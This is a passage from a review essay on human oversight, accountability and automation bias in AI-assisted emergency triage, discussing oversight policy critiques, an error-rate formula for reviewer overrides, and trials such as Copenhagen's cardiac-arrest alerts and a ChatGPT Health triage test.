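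Responsibility can be traced to someone too easily, because an investigator can nearly always find somebody in a long chain of designers, buyers and managers who might have asked one more question. Holding that person responsible would be fair only if they had the information and authority to act at the time. Nobody can check this if the hospital keeps no record of who set a threshold and on what evidence.

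### Oversight as reassurance

Green (2021) doubts that requirements for human oversight do much good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys about 40 such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight that these policies require. The policies nevertheless make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, and allow vendors and agencies to escape accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. On this view, an ineffective oversight requirement is worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix or reject the software.

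Green would put the burden of justification on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. That justification would then go through democratic review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. Under this proposal, Seattle's Fire Department would have had to show that dispatchers can judge a prompt properly while talking to a caller. It would also have had to tell the public that AI was involved, which it never did.

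A triage nurse has a real chance of catching some of the software's errors, because the nurse can see that a patient is gray and sweating, information the software may not have. The claim that "people can't perform the oversight" is therefore too sweeping for triage. But triage certainly has one cause of failure that Green has described. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have a tight schedule and many cases to review. The example was a decision to ban a Gmail account, which is less urgent than assessing a patient with chest pain.

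Requiring evidence in advance is also hard in practice because a department can't fully show that its nurses catch a tool's errors until they have used it. The one normative analysis among the 27 papers, by Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, suggests a way around this for SERP, a triage tool in Singapore with interpretable scoring. They would start with a silent trial and then introduce the tool cautiously under continuous evaluation, which they prefer to a conventional randomized trial. A silent trial doesn't test how nurses respond to the tool, so any approval under Green's scheme would have to be provisional at first. Tests with simulated patients could reduce this uncertainty.

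In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also worry about false reassurance, warning of an "illusion of human control" in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They would therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, rather than by whether a person was present. They also divide oversight into layers that work at different speeds. At a triage desk, the nurse would correct individual ratings in real time. A second group would look for patterns across weeks of ratings and have the software changed. A compliance officer would enforce the law and the contract.

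The slower layers of oversight can catch errors that no nurse could detect from a single patient, such as a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. They don't help the patient being triaged, and they can't replace the nurse. They also mean that more people can say someone else should have caught the error.

### Shared responsibility and a compensation fund

*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* describes a collective accountability model in which everyone involved in developing and deploying an AI system shares responsibility for the harm it causes. According to the review, this model prevents the diffusion of responsibility because nobody could avoid it by blaming someone else. The review also describes a program that would charge these parties fees to compensate patients, separately from any direct liability.

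The fund is the more convincing half. Patients wouldn't have to prove whether the nurse, the hospital or the software was at fault, and staff would have less reason to hide what happened. A fund also suits errors for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of such accidents. The fund's managers would still need a rule on which injuries qualify, and it would be hard to write because many patients given the right triage level also die or wait too long.

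The fund's weakness is that a careful vendor gains nothing from its care if every vendor pays the same fee. The managers could charge more to vendors and hospitals with more incidents, but that would give them a reason to report fewer. Strict liability, another option in the review, would make a developer or vendor pay for harm from its software even if it wasn't at fault. This puts the cost on the party best able to change the software, and a developer couldn't avoid paying by warning users that errors are possible. According to the review, lawmakers may want to cap the amounts so that companies keep developing new tools.

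The half about sharing responsibility is harder to defend because, like the US joint statement, it doesn't require anyone in particular to explain or investigate the decision. A fund can take over the duty to pay, but those other tasks still need to be assigned to someone specific, as in Rehman and colleagues' accountability matrix.

### Urgency against stakes

Lim and colleagues suggest that urgency could justify more flexible ethical and regulatory standards in some emergencies, while high stakes might demand stricter ones. These claims appear to conflict in a case such as a torn aorta, which is both urgent and deadly. They conflict less if we specify which standard we mean and when people have to meet it.

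Lim and colleagues point out that emergency staff may have no time to study how an AI system reached its recommendation, and may want only information that changes what they do next. That is a reason to keep explanations short at the triage desk. The people who choose the software months earlier have time for longer explanations and should still ask for them. Similarly, staff often can't get consent from an unconscious or panicking patient, but a hospital can tell the public in advance that it uses AI.

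Urgency gives almost no reason to loosen validation, because testing the software beforehand doesn't keep any patient waiting. The exception is a new kind of emergency in which the tool itself is needed quickly, but the COVID-19 chest-scan models are a discouraging precedent because they had a high risk of bias.

Time pressure is most persuasive as a reason to reduce blame. Lim and colleagues argue that both ethics and law treat intense pressure and uncertainty as mitigating. They add that paramedics are trained differently from doctors and often aim to stabilize a patient well enough, while a doctor might seek the best possible outcome, so judging a paramedic by a doctor's standard could be unfair. But this excuse applies only to the person under pressure, not to a manager who spent half a year buying the software or decided how many patients one nurse should see in an hour.

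The same reasoning suggests that urgency can justify requiring less of staff during an emergency if someone has already met the stricter standard that the stakes require. For example, a dispatcher can reasonably act on a cardiac arrest prompt without questioning it if the service has tested those prompts thoroughly. If the service hasn't tested them thoroughly, it is at fault, though the dispatcher may still be excused.

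Approving each recommendation is difficult in emergency triage because the patient has to wait during the review. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, acknowledge that review can delay urgent medical decisions and recommend oversight in proportion to risk. They put a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and on the loop for low-risk ones. This doesn't resolve cases where the risk is high because time is short.

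Whether the delay is worth it depends heavily on the queue. Suppose a nurse's check takes one minute, and catching an under-triaged torn aorta avoids the 64-minute delay in leaving for definitive care that the California study found for such patients. If the risk of death rises steadily with time, the check lowers their overall risk as long as it catches more than one under-triage in 64. Now suppose the nurse checks thirty people in a row and the man with the torn aorta is last. He waits thirty minutes longer, so the check has to catch nearly half of such cases to make up for the delay. For a patient in cardiac arrest, even a one-minute check may take too long.

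### When review reduces errors

Even if checking took no time, it could make ratings worse. A reviewer can miss the AI's errors and can also replace correct ratings with wrong ones. Three numbers determine the result:

- *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *f* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

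The errors that remain are the AI's uncaught ones plus those the reviewer adds:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In an example with invented numbers, the AI rates 5% of patients incorrectly, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct ratings. Among 1,000 patients, the AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but introduces 19 new ones among the 950 patients the AI rated correctly. Review therefore lowers the total from 50 errors to 49, or from 5% to 4.9%.

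Review helps if the final error rate is lower than *e*. Subtracting the uncaught errors from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ed, or equivalently:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

When an AI errs in 5% of cases, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to make a correct one wrong. In the example, the ratio is 20. The next table changes only the AI.

| AI's error rate | Final error rate after review | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which review still breaks even |
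|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% |

The better the AI becomes, the harder it is for the same reviewer to improve on it. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases, this reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. A service might still keep the reviewer in case the software fails. If a faulty update suddenly made the software wrong half the time, the reviewer would prevent 19 errors per hundred patients (last row). The service would be accepting extra errors on ordinary days in exchange for this protection, which would work only if the reviewer was still paying attention.

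The condition means that review reduces errors exactly when the reviewer corrects more ratings than they spoil, since they correct *ed* of all cases and spoil (1 − *e*)*f* of them. In the example, 20 of the 39 overrides were right. A department could therefore check the condition without knowing *e*, *d* and *f* separately, by auditing a sample of overrides to see whether more of them improved the rating than worsened it, though hindsight would make some of those verdicts doubtful.

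In practice, *d* and *f* vary with the circumstances, and measuring them takes experiments. Automation bias lowers both, and a nurse who accepts every rating leaves the AI's error rate unchanged. Deskilling is worse because it lowers *d* and may raise *f*. The formula also assumes that a rating is either right or wrong, but on a five-level scale a nurse can change a 5 to a 4 when the correct rating was 2.

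Most importantly, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the 20 ratings the reviewer corrected had all under-triaged emergencies, and the 19 the reviewer made wrong all moved patients up the queue unnecessarily. Most people would consider that review worthwhile, even though the error rate hardly changed. If a missed emergency does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary upgrade, the required ratio of *d* to *f* falls from 19 to 1.9. The reviewer could wrongly upgrade up to 21% of correctly rated patients before the harm outweighed the benefit.

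The factor of ten is a value judgment that testing cannot determine. Lim and colleagues suggest using discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that trade one good against another, to measure how much weight the public gives to competing considerations. In triage, researchers could ask how many patients should wait longer so that nurses miss one fewer emergency.

A department that accepts such a weighting could let nurses raise a suggested rating on their own but require a second opinion before they lower one. In the example, however, upgrading 21% of correctly rated patients means moving about 200 people ahead of others to catch 20 emergencies, and in a full waiting room each additional upgrade does more harm than the last.

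## Experiments on people and AI making triage decisions

Researchers can measure whether reviewers correct more AI ratings than they make wrong. They give one group advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, give a comparison group no advice, and compare the groups' decisions. The experiments closest to triage took place in an emergency call center and in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. The evidence on deliberately wrong advice comes mostly from doctors diagnosing written cases or reading X-rays, which is less hurried work than triage.

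### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who realizes that a patient's heart has stopped can send a full emergency team and talk the caller through chest compressions. From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service used software that estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest for every second of a call. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly split the calls that the software flagged into two groups. Dispatchers saw a conspicuous alert on their main screen for calls in one group, while the software recorded the alert without showing it for calls in the other. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

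| Calls with a confirmed cardiac arrest | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher started giving CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in recognition and instructions, and the timing suggests that dispatchers acted much the same whether or not they saw an alert. Yet the software flagged 85% of the cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognized 77.5%. If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more arrests.

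They had reason to be skeptical because more than four in five alerts were false. Following every alert would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. That may be worthwhile when ambulances are idle but not when every crew is out. The trial did not measure survival as an outcome, so it can't settle whether the extra responses would be justified.

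The trial also had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. By a rough calculation from the counts, the results are compatible with anything from 2 points worse to 7 points better. The trial could therefore have missed an improvement of 5 points, which would be well worth having. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they might have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them.

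Blomberg and colleagues regret not training the dispatchers more. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could check it only against the call itself.

The servers used in the trial were too small, and the software processed only about 75% of incoming calls. When no alert appeared, dispatchers could not tell whether the software had found nothing suspicious or was down. Dispatchers who had come to depend on alerts would have had no warning that about a quarter of calls were going unchecked.

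Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) later tested a much more versatile kind of AI in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave written cases to 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, half of whom could consult GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The physicians with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes somewhat better results since then, including a modest improvement in a later GPT-4 trial. It also suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians first learn how to use such tools.

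### Dividing the work in a simulated pandemic

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, built a simulated hospital to compare ways of sharing triage between a person and software. The player sends each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Beds run short, and patients deteriorate while they wait. Players first work alone and then try three arrangements:

- The software gives advice, and the player makes every decision.
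- The software and the player divide the patients between them, and the player can change the division.
- The software decides about every patient, using values that the player stated beforehand in a questionnaire. The player watches but can't intervene.

Seven health professionals took part in the study *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021). Three worked in hospitals, and four had experience of triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross. When the software's suggestion contradicted their own opinion, many of them took that as a reason to change their mind, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the advice came from ten people without medical expertise, and the software suggested the most popular choice among them for which a bed was free.

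The software explained its advice, but the professionals made little use of the explanations during the task because reading them took too long. One said that reading an explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients. The professionals still considered explanations useful when asked afterwards. A hospital that relied on a staff survey could therefore conclude that its explanations were working even if staff rarely had time to read them.

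Dividing the patients between the professionals and the software made the work faster, but most of the professionals found it hard to keep track because each bed the software filled was no longer available to them. When the software decided everything, all of them were uncomfortable, and some lost the motivation to supervise. They also didn't feel responsible for its decisions. The study had only seven participants, who all met the arrangements in the same order, so these observations need follow-up and can't be used to estimate how often staff would react this way.

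*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen et al., 2025) ran the simulation with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order of the three arrangements. A triage expert judged which decisions complied with the simulation's ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when the player and the software divided the patients, followed by when the software gave advice. When the software decided alone, compliance was not significantly better than when the player worked without the software.

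The players' ratings of control did not differ significantly between arrangements, even though one arrangement gave them no way to intervene. This is a problem for anyone who wants to verify human oversight by asking the overseers. People may feel in control because the results look reasonable, or they may be thinking only of the decisions they made themselves.

Some players also looked ahead in a way the software couldn't. They sent a very sick but otherwise fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to keep an intensive care bed free for someone sicker. As a result, they complied better with the guidelines across the whole group of patients, but an audit that checked overrides one at a time would have marked the decision as a mistake.

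The questionnaire on values was less successful. Players answered questions such as whether people under 60 should get priority for scarce beds, but their answers had no measurable relation to the triage decisions. This was true even when the software followed those answers, so the scoring may have been at fault. Players may also have had no firm views. In either case, a hospital shouldn't assume that a short questionnaire captures the values its software should follow.

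The simulation can't show which arrangement saves the most lives, because its model of how patients recover or die was only meant to be plausible. Van den Bosch and colleagues don't claim that the model is medically valid.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

In Copenhagen, correct alerts did not significantly change how often dispatchers recognized a cardiac arrest. To test whether clinicians follow bad advice, researchers have to give them incorrect advice, usually on written cases or stored images so that no patient is at risk.

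Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how AI predictions affected diagnoses by hospital clinicians in 13 US states (summarized in AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of these clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without (The Hospitalist). Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' unaided level, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023).

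On these averages, AI help would do more good than harm if fewer than about 28% of predictions were biased. But the average is a poor guide, because a biased model errs on a particular kind of patient. If it errs whenever the patient is over 80, nearly all the harm falls on people over 80, even if the overall results are good.

Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. All of the first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) gives these shares of correct ratings:

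| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If an AI system were wrong in 30% of cases, as the suggestions were in the second part of this test, very experienced radiologists reviewing its output would have an error rate of about 29%, barely better than the AI alone. Inexperienced radiologists would have an error rate of about 38%, worse than the AI alone. These figures can't be applied directly to triage, where the task, the suggestions and the time available all differ. But they support Proehl's concern about less experienced nurses who follow protocols strictly, since the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled.

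Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produce fluent arguments as well as ratings, and researchers have tested physicians by putting deliberate errors in those arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

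Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the three altered ones was about 28 points. Scores were lower even though consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups did so.

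This trial shows that physicians can still be misled by flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had been trained, it can't show whether training helps. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Other evidence suggests that it can. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

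### Explanations and warnings

In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians did no better when they were shown explanations of how biased AI models reached their conclusions, although the explanations might have helped them notice bad reasoning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

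A more recent experiment had a different result. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in radiology cases. Physicians who saw the model's reasoning for its diagnosis were better at finding and correcting its errors. The results may differ because a highlighted feature shows clinicians which information the software used but not why it should matter, whereas physicians can check the steps of a written argument. The two experiments also used different software, tasks and participants, which could also explain the difference.

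In triage, explanations that a nurse can absorb in a second may not expose errors, and the ones that do take longer than the nurse has. The result also weakens the case for the FDA's exemption for software that lets a professional review the basis of its recommendations, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that the basis was irrelevant and were still misled.

A warning about a specific recommendation might fit better into a one-minute triage decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the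 other half.

Three other language models together determined the traffic light's color, so the experiment tested AI checking AI, with the physician acting on the result. The light probably worked well partly because the researchers had planted the errors in one model's output, where the others had a good chance of noticing them. It would be less useful against an error that all four models shared, such as one caused by a patient's misleading description.

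### Feeling responsible for a decision

Software can also limit the overseer's choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In their study, 274 participants watched over a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty in each of ten short videos. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, the software grayed out options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating who was morally responsible.

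Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option could still have rejected it, but this was hardly a real choice because refusing would not have saved the drone. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

A triage screen that shows one level and a button to accept it resembles the single-option version, although a nurse who rejects the suggestion can normally enter another level. If the nurse feels less responsible but the law and the employer hold them just as responsible as before, they could end up in the position Elish describes, taking the blame for a decision that didn't feel like theirs. Graying out only the clearly dangerous levels, such as 4 and 5 for a patient with very low oxygen, should preserve more of the nurse's sense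 of responsibility. But in this experiment, removing only some of the options did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy improved only when the software left a single option, which was always the right one in the first nine videos.

Faas and colleagues are inconsistent on whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how participants judged the AI or its developer. The results section also reports no change for the developer, but it reports a significant difference in judgments of the AI between participants with one option and those with six. These are lay people's ratings after a simulated crash. They show how responsible people felt, and someone who felt little responsibility may still deserve blame.

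### Chatbots that advise patients directly

When a patient asks a chatbot whether to go to the hospital, no clinician decides whether to follow its answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health product for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, which produced 960 answers. Three physicians had independently sorted the cases into non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency.

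ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly at both extremes. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) and impending respiratory failure. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. The figures of 35% and 48% that the study's abstract gives for the two extremes are probably the shares the chatbot got right, although the wording makes them look like failure rates.

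The chatbot correctly identified textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). When a description played down the symptoms, the odds that the chatbot would recommend less urgent care rose nearly twelvefold. If the chance of such advice had been 10%, for example, that increase would raise it to 57%. This matters for patients like the man with the torn aorta. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

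The 960 answers come from only 60 stories, so they are weaker evidence than 960 separate cases would be. If the chatbot misjudges one emergency in all 16 versions, it adds 16 failures to the count. The 52% also can't be fairly compared with the third of critically ill patients whom nurses in California placed in lower-priority levels, because those nurses could see their patients, and nobody had selected or reworded the cases to be difficult. In the published peer review file for Ramaswamy's study, one reviewer thought that the pull toward the middle probably reflected the model's training data. If so, later versions may share the problem unless OpenAI has corrected for it, but the failure rates are for the product of early 2026 and may not hold for what people use now.

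Testing a chatbot with complete, well-written cases also leaves out the patient, who has to decide what to type and what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included these decisions in a randomized study of the general public. People who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their normal sources, although the models did better when they received the cases directly. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on both studies, Ranji argues that the decisive test will be real triage situations, where clinicians still have the advantage.

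Real users might do better than the test suggests, because they can answer follow-up questions or go to the hospital anyway. They might also do worse, by leaving out an important symptom. If over-triage by a chatbot sends large numbers of people with minor complaints to emergency departments, triage nurses have more patients to sort and less time for each.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

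Dispatchers in Copenhagen missed 22 cardiac arrests despite a correct alert on the screen, while planted errors misled physicians in Pakistan. These are opposite failures, and what people had learned to expect may explain part of the difference. Most of the alerts in Copenhagen were false, while the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had just seen ten correct ones. The professionals in the Dutch simulation trusted the advice because they thought it came from doctors. People seem to form a general level of trust in a system and then apply it to good and bad advice alike. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments changed the rate of false alerts while keeping everything else the same.

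If it is right, a general warning to be skeptical would make staff less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. Staff who hear repeatedly about automation bias might, for example, dismiss correct warnings about patients who look well. Gaube and colleagues call the goal "appropriate reliance", correcting an AI system's errors while trusting it when it works well. Measuring that requires recording how people respond to both right and wrong advice. The analysis in Copenhagen left out false alerts, so it can't show how well dispatchers resisted them. The trial in Pakistan reports one average over right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how much the physicians gained from the right ones.

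Simulated cases could exaggerate automation bias in triage, because a written case gives the reader little information that the AI doesn't have, while a triage nurse can see the patient.

The physicians in Pakistan, however, had more than twelve minutes per case and no patients waiting. Half the recommendations they saw contained errors, and a careful reader soon learns to check when errors are that common. If a triage tool is wrong for one patient in twenty, a nurse may see a long run of sensible ratings before a dangerous one, and may have stopped checking by then. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether this happens, or whether the nurse's own skill fades over a year.

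Written cases also leave out the queue, so a participant can rate every patient as urgent without delaying anyone. Beds did run out in the Dutch simulation, and that changed how people played. A trial on real patients would include the queue and the interruptions, but researchers can't ethically plant dangerous AI ratings in one. They could instead send actors with rehearsed symptoms through a working department and plant them in the actors' records, as long as staff could stop the exercise whenever a real patient needed them.

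## Triage AI in daily use and what staff say about it

Researchers have evaluated few AI systems in working emergency departments, where staff face queues and interruptions that most experiments leave out and may use the same software for years. These researchers have mostly measured speed and accuracy. When they ask staff about AI, staff raise other subjects, including who will answer for a mistake.

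### How much researchers have evaluated

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies, from January 2015 to February 2025, of AI that supports clinical decisions in emergency departments. The review probably missed some studies, because its search returned only 194 records. Few of the systems it covers had reached daily use. Of the 18 studies that gave enough detail, 12 concerned systems in development or pilot testing, and three concerned systems in full routine use.

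Twenty of the studies included an evaluation. Seven tested software only on old patient records, eight tested it live or on new patients, two followed a system after its launch, four collected the views of staff, and one used written cases (some studies did more than one of these). Saleem and colleagues didn't grade the studies' quality, so even the live evaluations may have been weak.

Most of these systems did not assign triage levels, but their results show why the choice of outcome measure matters. After one hospital introduced an AI alarm for heart attacks, the time from a patient's arrival to the opening of the blocked artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes. A combined measure of deaths, heart attacks and admissions for heart failure did not significantly improve over the following year. Eight minutes may be too small a change for one hospital to detect a benefit, but researchers who measured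 only treatment time would have reported a success. Another hospital's software warned doctors when a scan they had ordered seemed inappropriate. Doctors changed only 0.1% of all scan orders because of a warning, much as the Copenhagen dispatchers behaved similarly with and without alerts.

Software can also become less accurate after its launch without anyone changing it. One system in the review read nurses' triage notes and predicted whether the patient would need admission. Its accuracy fell from 83% in development to 74% in use, partly because patients and working practices had come to differ from those in its training data. Errors rose from 17 per hundred patients to 26. A nurse who sees one patient at a time can't notice such a decline, so somebody has to track the software's accuracy. Only three of 20 studies reported any arrangement for updating the software.

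One tool in the review might have helped the man with the torn aorta. Researchers in Japan built software to warn doctors of this condition, and in hospital records it was good at telling patients who had it from those who didn't. The researchers then had 14 physicians try it on written cases. The physicians liked it on the whole but worried about frequent alerts, disrupted work and bias in their own diagnoses. They had good reason to worry about alerts, because a torn aorta is so rare that even an accurate tool would raise many false alarms for each real case.

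Evidence of harm from tools in use is also thin. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools outside emergency departments, gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, although the studies defined under-triage differently. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage, but their samples were in the hundreds, so they could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

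### An acuity tool in three emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025) is the most informative study of a triage tool in use. It evaluates the tool that Levin and colleagues describe, which three emergency departments in one US health system introduced at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each site's launch with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

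| Level the nurse assigned | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The main change was that nurses put far fewer patients in level 3. These patients wait longest in many departments because they are neither urgent enough to go first nor simple enough for the fast track, where staff can treat minor cases without a bed. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute drop to the tool.

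According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, nurses became better at recognizing patients who later died in the hospital or went to intensive care, so the large rise in levels 4 and 5 does not seem to come from sending sick patients to the fast track. The sickest patients also waited over two hours less to move to critical care. This is encouraging because a department can usually catch more emergencies by calling more patients urgent, but these nurses did so while putting a smaller share of patients in the top two levels. However, chest pain became more common among patients in the low levels. A low level is probably right for most people with chest pain, but the study would have included too few patients with torn aortas to show whether it was right for them.

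The study had no comparison departments without the tool. The launches also spanned the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the number and type of patients changed for reasons unrelated to the software, and adjustment can only partly correct for that. Taylor and colleagues used deaths and intensive care admissions to judge the ratings' accuracy, but they didn't establish whether patients fared better after leaving the department. Some of the evaluators had created the tool.

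The researchers also recorded whether nurses agreed with the tool's suggestions. Nurses who agreed often were generally more accurate than the tool alone, while those who agreed less were always less accurate than it. Overrides apparently improved accuracy overall in the first group and reduced it in the second. Taylor and colleagues don't conclude that agreeing with the tool made nurses more accurate. The high-agreement nurses may have been more skilled to begin with, and skilled nurses will often reach the same rating as an accurate tool.

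A manager who saw only these results might press nurses with low agreement rates to follow the tool. That would probably raise their accuracy at first, but it would remove any protection they offer if the tool fails, and it could discourage correct overrides. Agreement rates are also a poor measure of automation bias, because the records look the same whether a nurse assesses the patient and independently reaches the tool's rating or accepts the rating without checking it.

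Another study suggests that adding a nurse's judgment to a model's prediction doesn't always make it more accurate. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a comparison at six Mount Sinai emergency departments. For 46,912 visits, nurses at triage and a model each predicted whether the patient would need admission. The nurses were right in 81.6% of cases and the model in 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. Predicting admission differs from judging urgency, though. A patient with a broken hip will almost certainly need a bed but can often wait longer than one with an allergic reaction who goes home the same evening.

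The departments in Taylor's study may have come to depend on the tool to handle their patient numbers, whatever its effect on nurses' skills. Levin and colleagues report that the three departments handled 7,795 more visits in the period after the launch, without more staff or space, and that revenue rose by $15.4 million. They estimate that most of this was profit if the hospital's costs are largely fixed, and very little if every visit costs the same. Levin works for Danaher, a diagnostics company, and the costs come from a model, not from the hospitals' accounts. But a hospital that accepts even part of the argument has a strong reason to fill the time the tool saves with more patients. If the tool then failed and stays returned to their old length, the departments would have nearly 10% more patients in them at any moment than before they bought it.

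### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted before outsiders tested it

The history of a widely used sepsis model shows that independent validation can be useful but can come late. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis. The model isn't a triage tool, but it scores patients in emergency departments as well as on wards.

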